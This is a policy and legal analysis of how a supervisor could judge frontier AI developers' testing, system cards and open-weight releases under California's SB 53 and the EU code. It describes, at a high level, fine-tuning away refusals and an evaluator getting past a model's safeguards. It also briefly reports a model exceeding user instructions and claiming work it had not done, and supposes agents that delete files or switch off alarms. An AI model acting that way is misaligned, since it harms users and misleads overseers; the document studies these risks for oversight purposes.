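In this case, the new model is far better than its predecessor at finding software flaws. The developer spends five days running its old hacking tests. The model passes nearly all of them, so they no longer show how much it can do, but nobody builds harder ones. An outside evaluator says it needs more time for testing, but the developer releases the model to the public on schedule.

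The likely ruling is a matter requiring attention, because the company was imprudent to release a model without a test that could detect its most dangerous new ability. Developers, the experts surveyed in 2023 and the drafters of the European code all accept that a company should evaluate dangerous capabilities before deployment. The examiner does not have to show that five days are too few, which would be difficult when several leading companies have given outsiders about a week. The company can cite that common practice to defend the length of its testing, but not to excuse leaving out this test.

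The harm limb requires a specific route to a catastrophe. Here, criminals with ordinary accounts could use the model to find flaws in the software that runs hospitals or power stations. The developer set its safeguards without knowing how much help the model could give, so it may have made them too weak. Harm is therefore reasonably foreseeable if the examiner can point to test results or past attacks that make this route plausible.

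The developer would argue, with some justification, that delay is expensive. A radio receiver cost the owner of the *T.J. Hooper* very little, whereas three more weeks of testing might cost an AI company $100 million in sales. If the attack in question would do $50 billion of damage, the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of the attack by more than 0.2 percentage points, and nobody can estimate so small a change. But the developer could have sold the model only to vetted customers, or blocked the hacking work, while it built the harder tests. Either option would have cost much less than a full delay, which makes the decision to go ahead harder to defend.

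The finding should specify the work the developer must do. For example, the developer might have to block requests to find flaws in industrial software until it has tested the model on harder targets and someone outside the company has reviewed the results. If the finding only required 20 business days of testing, the developer could spend them repeating the old tests.

The supervisor would make no finding if the developer had built the harder tests during training, run them on several checkpoints and used the last five days to confirm the results on the final version. If the developer had released the model only to a few vetted customers, the supervisor would probably issue an observation. An unsafe-practice finding would be appropriate if the developer's own testers had found a reliable way past the safeguards and the developer had released the model without fixing the weakness. The risk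 would be abnormal in that case because a prudent company would have removed much of it before launch.

### Ruling on a jump tested only on an earlier version

Another developer, whose model has the same new abilities, builds hard tests and gives outside evaluators 20 business days with a checkpoint. It then trains the model for two more weeks, partly on programming, and releases the result without repeating any of the tests.

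The supervisor should again issue a matter requiring attention, and the prudence limb is easier to satisfy here than in the five-day case. The developer had the right tests and could have run a selection of them on the final model in a day or two, which is very little compared with the four weeks it had already spent. Judge Hand's reasoning about precautions that impose little burden applies almost exactly. The supervisor would require the developer to repeat the tests on the released version and, for future models, to record which version each test was run on.

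The evaluators' clean report is good evidence about the checkpoint they tested. The developer might argue that it also makes harm from the final model unlikely, but the extra training was in hacking, the skill that made the model dangerous. If the last two weeks of training had changed only the model's tone, and a quick comparison had shown no difference in its hacking scores, the earlier tests would still be good evidence and the examiner would have no finding to make.

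An unsafe-practice finding would need more. For example, a developer's quick benchmarks could show another large jump after the evaluators had finished, and its managers could decide not to tell the evaluators. Or a developer could replace the safeguards after the evaluators had tested them and never check whether the new ones worked. In either case, the examiner would have to show that the change made a catastrophe substantially more likely than if the company had repeated the tests and acted on the results.

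## Release without a system card

A supervisor could demand a developer's private test results, but customers and researchers usually know only what appears in the system card. When a developer releases a model without one, outsiders cannot tell whether nobody tested the model, the developer tested it but published nothing, or the developer will publish a report that comes too late or contains too little to be useful. The model may be dangerous if nobody tested it, but it may be safe if it was tested well and only the report is late.

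### Four disputed releases

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in late March 2025 and advertised it as its most capable model yet. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported that the model still had no card two weeks later. Google said it had tested the model before release and a report was on its way. It published a six-page card about three weeks after the launch and a longer report in late June. Google had called the first public version a "preview" and planned to publish the detailed report with the final version.

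In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind, the division that builds Gemini, of breaking the commitments Google had made in Seoul. They objected to the delay and to the lack of detail about outside evaluations, as Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*. They also asked Google to count a model as deployed as soon as the public can use it. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute and other outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5.

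OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and said it would not publish a technical safety report. It argued that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", because the company's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. Those two models came out two days later with a system card, so GPT-4.1's first customers had no published tests of the stronger models to consult either.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a card and did not answer questions about whether one existed. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at the rival developer Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless", according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Marks also pointed to examples of Grok 4 searching for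 Elon Musk's views before answering political questions, and xAI then changed the model's instructions. The company published a card in August.

On 5 March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and the more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro, but it published a system card only for Thinking. Critics complained that Pro was probably the world's best model for some dangerous tasks and that OpenAI had released it without publishing any safety tests. They first thought this problem was new, but later acknowledged that OpenAI's Pro models had lacked their own system cards since at least o3-pro in 2025. They also accepted that Pro was probably the Thinking model with extra software that makes several attempts at a problem and combines or selects among them. They thought a catastrophe was highly unlikely, mainly because OpenAI's other safeguards still applied.

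OpenAI had explained its approach for earlier Pro models. It referred users of o3-pro to o3's system card because both used the same underlying model. For the Pro version of GPT-5, it treated the ordinary version's results as strong proxies and did not repeat most of the tests.

But repeated attempts can make a large difference. Suppose a model solves a hard biology problem in 10% of its attempts. If it makes eight independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%, and software that always recognised the right answer would raise the model's score to that level. Real software makes mistakes, and a model's attempts tend to fail in similar ways, so the actual gain is usually smaller. OpenAI evidently recognised the problem, because it did run its biological tests on the Pro version of GPT-5, which was close to one of the company's danger thresholds.

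None of these models was clearly released untested. Google's report was late, and the first version had little detail. If Hendrycks was right, xAI had tested Grok 4 but published nothing at launch. OpenAI decided that GPT-4.1 did not need a report and that a card for GPT-5.4 Thinking was enough for GPT-5.4 Pro. When the models came out, outsiders mostly had to trust the companies about testing.

### From promises to law

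In July 2023 Google, OpenAI and other companies promised the White House that they would publish reports on major public releases more powerful than the current state of the art. The reports would cover safety evaluations, important limitations, effects on society and adversarial testing results. The wording supports OpenAI's defence of GPT-4.1, since a company need not report on a model weaker than the best available. It counts against Google, which had said that Gemini 2.5 Pro led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". xAI did not publicly join the 2023 pledge, but the following year it signed the Seoul commitments, which also called for public information about capabilities and risk assessments.

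These promises left companies free to argue about when a report was due and which models needed one. SB 53 has settled some of those arguments in California since January 2026. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Making a model available to a third party counts as deployment unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A small trial with outside testers would therefore not count, but a "preview" open to the general public almost certainly would.

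Every frontier developer must give basic facts in the report, such as the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took to follow its own framework. It can put all this in a system card. It may remove details to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must generally explain what kind of details it removed and why. It must also keep the complete version for five years.

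Only large developers face the $1 million penalty, and only the attorney general can seek it. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, the penalty is about 0.2% of annual revenue. A company losing sales to a rival might accept that fine to launch three weeks early. A supervisor's power to order a correction, and to keep checking until the company makes it, could matter more than the fine.

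New York's RAISE Act will require the same reports from January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, Governor Kathy Hochul had objected that an earlier version lacked "adequate specificity". The state's new office could add to the requirements, for example by asking for information after a critical safety incident.

Signatories to the European code send a detailed Model Report to the AI Office and publish a shorter version only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

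| | State transparency report | EU Model Report | EU public summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | Anyone | The AI Office | Anyone |
| Deadline | Before or at deployment | By the time the model goes on the market, with a possible delay of 15 business days | None stated |
| Main contents for the largest developers | Summaries of risk assessments, results and outside evaluators' involvement | The developer's reasons for accepting the remaining risk, and the evidence behind them | A high-level description of results and safeguards |
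| What the developer may remove | Trade secrets and details that affect security or public safety | Only what national security laws require | Sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards |

A signatory can use the delay of 15 business days, or three weeks, only if the AI Office thinks it is acting in good faith. It must also send an interim report immediately, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. The public waited about three weeks for Google's first card on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The code would not let a company go that long without reporting anything, even though the report is confidential.

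The exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models, described earlier, also lets a signatory skip the public summary if its new model creates no materially greater risk than a reference model. The reference model must normally have gone through a full risk assessment, and the AI Office must have received the report on it. But a model that was on the market before the code appeared in July 2025 can serve as a reference without either step, provided the signatory knows enough about it and has no good reason to think its risks unacceptable. A developer could therefore compare its new model with an old one it never published much about. The signatory must allow a safety margin for what it does not know, but outsiders may be unable to check the comparison.

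The exemption is sensible for small updates, because nobody needs to read the same results twice. But a supervisor should require any developer that uses it to name the reference model publicly and explain why it thinks the new model is no riskier. The explanation might take a page, and it would let outsiders see when a company had stretched the comparison too far.

### Alleged breaches and what officials have done

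The first public complaint under SB 53 concerned a model that had a system card. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if the model could also work independently over long periods, and that it believed the model could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and pointed to a clarification in the card. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

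In September, the Midas Project made a more relevant accusation: that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing the risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the accusation is right, the models may have had plenty of documentation but still lacked a required part. An examiner would first have to compare OpenAI's framework with everything the company had published by the release date.

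xAI, which now also calls itself SpaceXAI, has an uneven record. Just after California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, reported that the company had violated its new safety policy when it released Grok Code Fast 1. xAI (2025) later published a framework that it said complied with SB 53. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the company reported how often the model answered harmful requests and said that it had given outside evaluators an early version.

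A model card for Grok 4.5 exists, although Forkast's *SpaceXAI ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6 without a model card* reported that the company had released the model with no card and no safety benchmarks. Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026) made the same complaint about the card for Grok 4.6 in August. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* states that its primary purpose is to detail the model's capabilities. A model card satisfies SB 53 only if it has the required contents. To decide whether SpaceXAI complied, an examiner would need to know when it published the Grok 4.5 card, whether the card summarised any assessment of catastrophic risk, and how much computing power went into training the model.

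None of these complaints is known to have led to a penalty. The attorney general's most visible action is a subpoena served on OpenAI in late September over an incident involving its agents and Hugging Face. The office is also monitoring the industry's compliance with state law, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Department of Justice, 2026), which announced the subpoena. SB 53 did not cover the incident, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI, which had opposed the law, has since asked the state to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

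California has no regular way to discover a missing or misleading report. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint fits that prediction, since it came from a private group. A supervisor with continuous access would not have to wait for such a complaint.

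### Does a missing document harm anyone?

A developer's best defence is that a missing card does not make a model more dangerous. If Grok 4 was safe the day before xAI published its card, it was equally safe the day after. The bank agencies told their examiners to concentrate on material risks instead of paperwork, and an AI examiner who can read the original test results should need a public summary even less. A card may also show criminals where a model's safeguards are weak.

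A duty to publish may even discourage testing. Forkast reported that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 described cases in which the model exceeded users' instructions and claimed to have done work it had not done. A company that looks hard for such faults and publishes them attracts criticism, while a competitor that does neither may appear to have a safer product. If legislators require publication but not testing, a cynical developer could test very little and still comply.

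This is a good argument against treating every missing card as a dangerous practice, but it leaves out the people who make decisions without access to the developer's records. A hospital that wants to connect an AI agent to its patient records needs to know whether the agent sometimes deletes files when it meets an obstacle. The supervisor may know, but its information is largely confidential. If the developer found this fault and said nothing, the hospital may not take a precaution it would otherwise have taken.

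Researchers use system cards to check whether a developer's conclusions follow from its tests. Before GPT-5.4 Pro came out, the critics accidentally ran a set of biology tests on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of the Thinking version, at a cost of $6,000. Pro did noticeably better, but OpenAI had published no safety results for Pro that they could compare with their own. Other developers can also learn from a card that describes a new danger or a better test.

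Public reports also help the supervisor. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of departing from its framework because both the framework and the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex were public. The complaint may be wrong, but it raised a precise question at no cost to the state. Such outside scrutiny is especially valuable to a supervisor with few staff, and it makes excessive leniency harder to hide. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy while the risks are still uncertain. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also considers mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

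The developer's argument is therefore strongest against a finding based on harm, and much weaker once a legislature has required publication. A legislature may reasonably decide that the public should have certain information without proving that each omission endangers somebody. US banks, for instance, must file regular public financial reports, and a financially sound bank that refused would still break the law.

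### Rulings on the three failings

No authority has ruled on the releases described above. The rulings below apply the supervisory test to each kind of conduct, first without a legal duty to publish and then under a duty like California's.

| Failing | Without a legal duty | With a legal duty |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tested the model | Matter requiring attention if it may have dangerous new capabilities, otherwise an observation at most | The same, plus a matter requiring attention for any substantive breach |
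| The developer tested it but published nothing | Observation | Matter requiring attention |
| The report was late or thin | Observation at most | Correction for a minor breach, matter requiring attention for a serious or repeated one |

A missing card may mean that nobody tested the model, which is a bigger problem. The examiner should ask for the test records at once and, if there are none, apply the same reasoning as for shortened testing before a large capability jump. A model that is probably no more capable than an old, well-tested one would need only a quick comparison. An unsafe-practice finding would be appropriate if the previous model already needed strong safeguards and the developer released a much more capable successor without tests or comparable safeguards.

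Under SB 53, a large developer that had made no assessment would probably be in breach of its own framework, and writing a card would not fix that. An honest card would reveal the missing assessment, and a card that implied there had been one could breach the law's separate ban on materially false or misleading statements. The supervisor should require the tests as well as the card, and might restrict the model's riskiest uses until the company had finished testing.

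If the developer ran sound tests and published nothing, the ruling depends most on whether the law required it to publish. If the law did not, its conduct may still fail the prudence limb, especially if it signed the Seoul commitments and most of its rivals publish cards. Summarising finished tests takes little work, so the developer would need a good reason not to. But if the tests were adequate and the safeguards matched the results, the harm limb remains unmet, and the supervisor can issue no more than an observation.

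The ruling would change if the records contained a warning that customers needed. Suppose tests showed that an agent sometimes switched off alarms to finish a task, and the developer then sold it to water utilities but didn't tell them about the fault. Its silence would remove a safeguard against a foreseeable disaster. Even without a statute, the supervisor should issue a matter requiring attention and require the developer to warn those customers immediately. If the developer had hidden the fault to protect its sales, and a warning would have prevented most of the risk, the gravest finding would be justified.

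Where the law requires publication, publishing nothing is a substantive breach whether or not the model is dangerous. The developer should have a few days to publish the report, since the testing is already done. If it had instead published a report with sensitive results removed and explained the removal, as SB 53 allows, the examiner would compare the public and private versions and make no finding if the reasons were sound.

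A missing report matters most in the first weeks after release, when customers decide whether to use a model and for what. If a technical fault delays the report by a day, the developer should only have to fix the fault. If the report on a company's most capable model is three weeks late, the supervisor should issue a matter requiring attention, even if the company always intended to publish. Before the law existed, the supervisor would have issued an observation for the same delay, or nothing if the company had published the main safety results at launch and explained what was still to come.

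Length is a poor test of whether a report is adequate, because even a hundred pages of benchmark scores might not satisfy SB 53. A six-page report could satisfy it by summarising the risk assessments and their results and giving the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. If a short report contains everything the law requires, the examiner can suggest improvements but cannot demand them. If the developer left out a test that contradicted its main conclusion, the report may be misleading, and the supervisor should issue a matter requiring attention.

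### Who decides whether a model is new or frontier

A company can avoid all of this if it can decide for itself that its model is not new, or not a frontier model. California leaves some of that choice to the developer, whose framework must explain how it determines when a model has changed enough to need a new report. But the developer cannot define a frontier model as the best one it sells, because the statute sets a threshold of more than 10²⁶ operations, counting both the original training and later modifications.

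Under that definition, OpenAI's argument about GPT-4.1 would have been irrelevant, because whether the law covers a model depends on the computing power threshold, not on how the model compares with its competitors. Computing power is easy to define but hard for outsiders to check, because companies rarely publish the figure. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, and must consider whether outsiders can verify them. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) expects the law's scope to evolve as a result.

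The European approach is better for deciding whether a model is new, because it is based on what has changed. Signatories must update their Model Report if further training, new tools or more computing power during use materially changes what the model can do and undermines their reasons for accepting the risk. If the change is deliberate, they must finish the update before putting the changed model on the market. Under the code, one model can also have many versions, and OpenAI could not treat GPT-5.4 Pro as already assessed merely because it used the same weights as Thinking. OpenAI would have to show that the extra attempts did not materially increase the risk, or that its tests of Thinking had already accounted for them.

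A supervisor should let the developer make the first decision, since the developer knows its models best, but require it to record its reasons before release. The developer should compare the new model with the last fully assessed version, separately for each serious danger, because a model can be weaker than its predecessor at mathematics but better at finding software flaws. A model can also be less capable overall but so cheap that far more people use it. The examiner should be free to reject the developer's classification, but should not punish a reasonable one that later proves wrong.

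In a case like GPT-4.1, the supervisor would make no finding if the developer had compared the model with one it had already assessed and found no greater risk. Saying "our other model is better" would not be enough if that model was unreleased and nobody outside the company had seen its results. If there were no legal duty, the supervisor would then suggest that the developer publish a short comparison.

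In a case like GPT-5.4 Pro, the developer should run its most important tests on the version that customers will use and add the results to the existing card. If the scores were nearly the same as those already in the card, one paragraph would be enough. If they were materially higher and the developer had published nothing, the supervisor should treat Pro as a substantially modified model and issue a matter requiring attention under a law like California's. The developer might reply that its framework defines a modified model by changes to the weights alone. If it had published that definition before the release, it could fairly rely on it to avoid a fine for past conduct, but the supervisor should still require it to report the higher scores and change the definition before the next launch.

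## Releasing model weights to the public

A developer has little control over model weights once it has published them, whereas it can add missing detail to a system card after launch. While a model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can watch for misuse, fix faults and close accounts. Once the weights are public, anyone can run the model without the developer's involvement.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) explains that a developer cannot fully withdraw a model after releasing its weights. The developer can take the files down and ask hosting sites to do the same, but existing copies keep working and their owners can pass them on. By default, it also cannot see what people do with the model. It might persuade companies that run open models for customers to watch for misuse, but a criminal could run the model elsewhere.

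Users can also remove the safeguards. A model refuses dangerous requests because its developer trained it to, and anyone who has the weights can train it to stop refusing. An examiner should assume that somebody will, and should judge an open-weight model by what it can do without its refusals. Safeguards on closed models can fail too, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) got past GPT-5.5's in six hours. But the developer of a closed model can fix such a flaw for every user at once.

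### The leading open models and their lag

The most capable open-weight model in early December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared it with publicly available closed models on a combined index. The first closed model to reach its score was Claude Fable 5.1, 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. The leading American open-weight model was Ergo, which Amazon (2026) released on 1 December.

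Other prominent developers include Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai in China, Mistral in France and Meta in the United States. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a summary of a Hugging Face report, says that most of the top-ranked models by popularity on Hugging Face's platform are Chinese. Developers have built more than 170,000 modified models from Alibaba's Qwen series alone.

The research group Epoch AI also tracks the gap in general ability. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimate the gap in hacking ability.

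| Ability and date | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | Raschka |
| General, 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 177 days | Raschka |
| General, average since January 2026 | The best available at the time | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| General, autumn 2026 | Leading open models | 2 to 5 months | 凤凰网 |
| Hacking, July 2026 | Leading open models | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
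| Hacking, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, from Z.ai | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

A single figure for general ability can mislead a supervisor. In Amazon's comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 77.9 to 71.2 on a software engineering test, but scored 35.7 to Astra's 67.9 on a test of scientific computing. An examiner worried about hacking needs to know how far open models lag behind closed ones in hacking specifically. As Raschka notes, closed developers may also have reached these levels earlier with unreleased models.

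### The case for release

Supporters of open weights have a strong case, and much of it rests on the same facts that worry a supervisor. Because nobody can recall a released model, a hospital can build a service on it without worrying that the developer will change or withdraw the model. The hospital can also run the model on its own computers, so it doesn't have to send patients' records to another company.

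Independent research also depends on access to weights. Kapoor and colleagues write that weights are essential for several kinds of work on safety and on how models work internally. A closed model's built-in safeguards can make some studies impossible, and researchers who rely on it may be unable to repeat their experiments after the developer retires the model.

Competition from open models has brought prices down. According to 凤凰网, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had a list price of $4.40 per million output tokens (fragments of words), compared with $50 for Claude Fable 5, and did better on one test of web design. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that eight of the ten most heavily used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, had open weights. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, campaigns for openness, but it gives good examples,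 such as a New Zealand broadcaster that is building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with too few speakers to interest most commercial developers.

A society that relies on a few models is also fragile. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meltdown and Spectre, two security flaws that affected a vast number of computers because so many used processors from the same makers. A wider variety of models should be less likely to all fail in the same way.

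The argument about power may be the most important. If a handful of companies control the best models, they decide what everyone else may do with AI, and a government could gain the same control by pressuring them. This concern grows as models improve, so a supporter can accept that better models are more dangerous and still want developers to publish the weights. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that these benefits have limits. For example, publishing weights does not reveal a model's training data, and it is unlikely to reduce a few companies' control of computing hardware.

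A supervisor does not have to settle this debate. But under Judge Hand's formula, the burden of a precaution should include what the public loses when a developer withholds a model.

### The marginal-risk argument

In 2024 many people were arguing about the dangers of open models without saying what they were comparing them with. Kapoor and colleagues proposed measuring marginal risk against a stated baseline, such as existing technology or closed models. Under their method, an analyst identifies the threat and the likely attacker, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The analyst next examines the evidence of added risk and how easily defenders could respond to it, and finally states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

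They found that six of seven earlier studies had left out part of this analysis. In their own preliminary assessments, open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, but considerable risk in making sexual images of real people without consent. At the time, they knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded in automating the search for flaws with open models. Those models have since become far more capable, so the conclusion about software flaws is out of date, but the method is still useful.

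To illustrate the argument with an invented example, suppose a developer has a model that is unusually good at hacking. If it keeps the model on its own servers, the yearly chance of an attack that does $50 billion of damage is 0.1%. If it publishes the weights, the chance rises to 0.7%. Publishing therefore adds 0.6 percentage points to the yearly chance and $300 million to the expected yearly damage.

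Suppose another developer will publish an equally capable model in four months whatever the first one does. Criminals would have the ability from then on anyway, so the first developer has added 0.6 percentage points for only a third of a year, which is 0.2 points, or $100 million. If the equivalent model were seven months away, the figure would be $175 million. With no equivalent for ten years, it would be $3 billion. The figure therefore depends about as much on the lag between models as on the danger.

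Kapoor and colleagues caution that their framework cannot be used to decide whether to release a model. It does not compare added risks with added benefits, and it leaves out unforeseen dangers.

### When every developer makes the same argument

Suppose three developers have equally dangerous models and plan to publish them in January, February and March. If none of them published, nobody else could match the models for two years. The January developer counts one month of added risk, or $25 million in the example above. The February and March developers count no added risk, because the ability is already public. Together, the three bring the danger forward by two years, at an expected cost of $600 million, but their calculations include only $25 million of that.

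A Minnesota court faced a similar problem in a 1920 case, in which a fire started by a railway engine may have merged with another fire before it burned the plaintiff's property. The railway was liable if its fire was a material cause of the damage, even if the other fire would have done the same damage anyway. Otherwise, two careless people could each avoid paying by blaming the other.

The comparison is weaker if the supervisor has no authority over the other developers. Suppose the February and March developers are Chinese companies that will release their models no matter what an American supervisor decides. The January developer would then be right that holding back its model would avert only $25 million of expected damage. But a Chinese supervisor could say the same about American companies, so the best remedy would be an agreement between governments.

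Without an agreement, the supervisor should count only models that people can already download. A developer that expects an equivalent model next month can wait a month to see whether it appears. Waiting does little harm if the developer is right, and may prevent a good deal if it is wrong. Expected competition also reduces the benefits of publishing early. If an equivalent model is four months away, publishing now gives the public only four extra months of access to that level of ability, and many users could have it through the developer's servers in the meantime.

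### OpenAI's worst-case study

Ordinary safety tests often measure how reliably a model refuses harmful requests, which reveals little about an open-weight model once somebody has removed its refusals. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous a determined attacker could make it (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed a technically skilled attacker with a computing budget of millions of dollars, but unable to train such a model from scratch.

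The team removed the model's refusals and trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. They compared these versions with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and also compared the biology version with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help to create known threats.

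The modified model refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities. In biology, it scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and lower on the other three. On tests by the outside group SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing. The hacking version improved only slightly and still scored below o3. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

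Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little biological capability but would not substantially advance what was already available, and their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish. They had not given the rival open models the same hostile training, so the comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss added. But they may have underestimated the danger, because their training sets were small, their tools were simple, most of their tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, and OpenAI was judging its own product.

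Even so, an examiner could reasonably treat the study as a good example of prudence, because the team tested the model a criminal might make from the one OpenAI planned to publish. The work is expensive, but a few million dollars is far less than the $100 million of expected damage in the example above.

Wallace and colleagues also warned that developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk. If each release is 5% more dangerous than the last, no single increase looks large, but the danger nearly doubles after 14 releases. A supervisor should therefore compare a model with a fixed danger threshold as well as with the latest competing model.

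### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

If users can train a model's refusals away, a developer might try to keep the model from learning the dangerous material at all. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this with several small models, each with 6.9 billion parameters and trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They screened the training text for words linked to biological threats. In one version they discarded every flagged document, which removed about 8% of the main training set. In another, they used a second program to restore some harmless documents for the final stage of training. The screening took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

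The filtered models did poorly on proxy questions for knowledge of biological weapons, but the team observed no loss of unrelated abilities. The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as models with the best safeguards added after training. Earlier research had found that a few hundred steps or fewer could usually undo such safeguards.

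This is the most encouraging result so far for combining openness with safety, but it has important gaps. A filtered model can still use dangerous information it is given, for instance through a search tool. None of the defences withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied information. The hostile training text was also less than a thousandth the size of the models' original training data, so an attacker with more resources could do more.

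OpenAI had less success with a milder measure. It roughly halved the amount of certain biological material in gpt-oss's training data, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well in biology as a similar model trained without the reduction. Half of a very large collection may still be enough to learn from. Filtering is also less promising against hacking, because a model that understands software well enough to repair it already knows much of what an attacker needs.

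### Open models and hacking in 2026

In July 2026 the British and American governments jointly assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3. One of the tests in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measured whether a model could turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models.

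Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, did much better. On 8 December AISI reported that it had performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into. Neither model completed the hardest one. In June Anthropic had given only a few trusted partners access to Mythos 5 without its cybersecurity blocks. About five months later, anyone could download a model that did about as well on these tests.

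AISI concluded that the gap between open and closed models had stayed roughly the same, while the hacking ability available to everyone had increased. A supervisor who looked only at the gap would see little change. The increase also raises the baseline for marginal risk, so a developer could now publish a far more capable hacking model than gpt-oss and still claim that it adds no new risk.

### American and European policy

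The US government has so far left open-weight models largely alone. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the voluntary framework for testing models before release would not apply to open-weight models, according to three people familiar with the framework. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, adds that the government might review open models later if their capabilities improve sharply.

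The exemption was easier to defend in August, when the best open models were well behind at hacking. It is still an odd choice, because testing before release matters most when the developer cannot fix the model afterwards. But testing only American open models would offer limited protection, because Americans could download a foreign model that had never been through the process.

The US government debated a ban on open models and rejected it, according to Mozilla. As of October, it had not put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to named companies. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes procurement bans, technical defences and support for American competitors instead.

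The EU's AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from some duties, such as preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. These developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and let people use, modify and share the model freely, so a licence that allows only research would not be enough.

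The exemption ends when a model poses systemic risk, and the developer then has the same duties as any other provider of such a model. EU law presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ training operations, and the European Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer. Designation may matter more than the presumption, because Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used only 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, a leading open model in early 2026. California and New York make no general exception for open weights, but their threshold of 10²⁶ operations is about 17 times that estimate.

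The EU also has the stronger legal powers, but even a recall could not retrieve copies from people's computers. The European code accepts a form of the marginal-risk argument, since a signatory need not protect a model's weights from theft if the model is less capable than one that people can already download.

### An act that nobody can discontinue

The bank rule covers single acts as well as repeated conduct, but its definition also refers to the harm a practice would do "if continued". This wording suits a bank that keeps making careless loans, because an order to stop would prevent further losses. But a developer publishes a set of weights only once, so by the time an examiner issues a finding, there may be nothing left to stop, even though the copies could remain dangerous for years.

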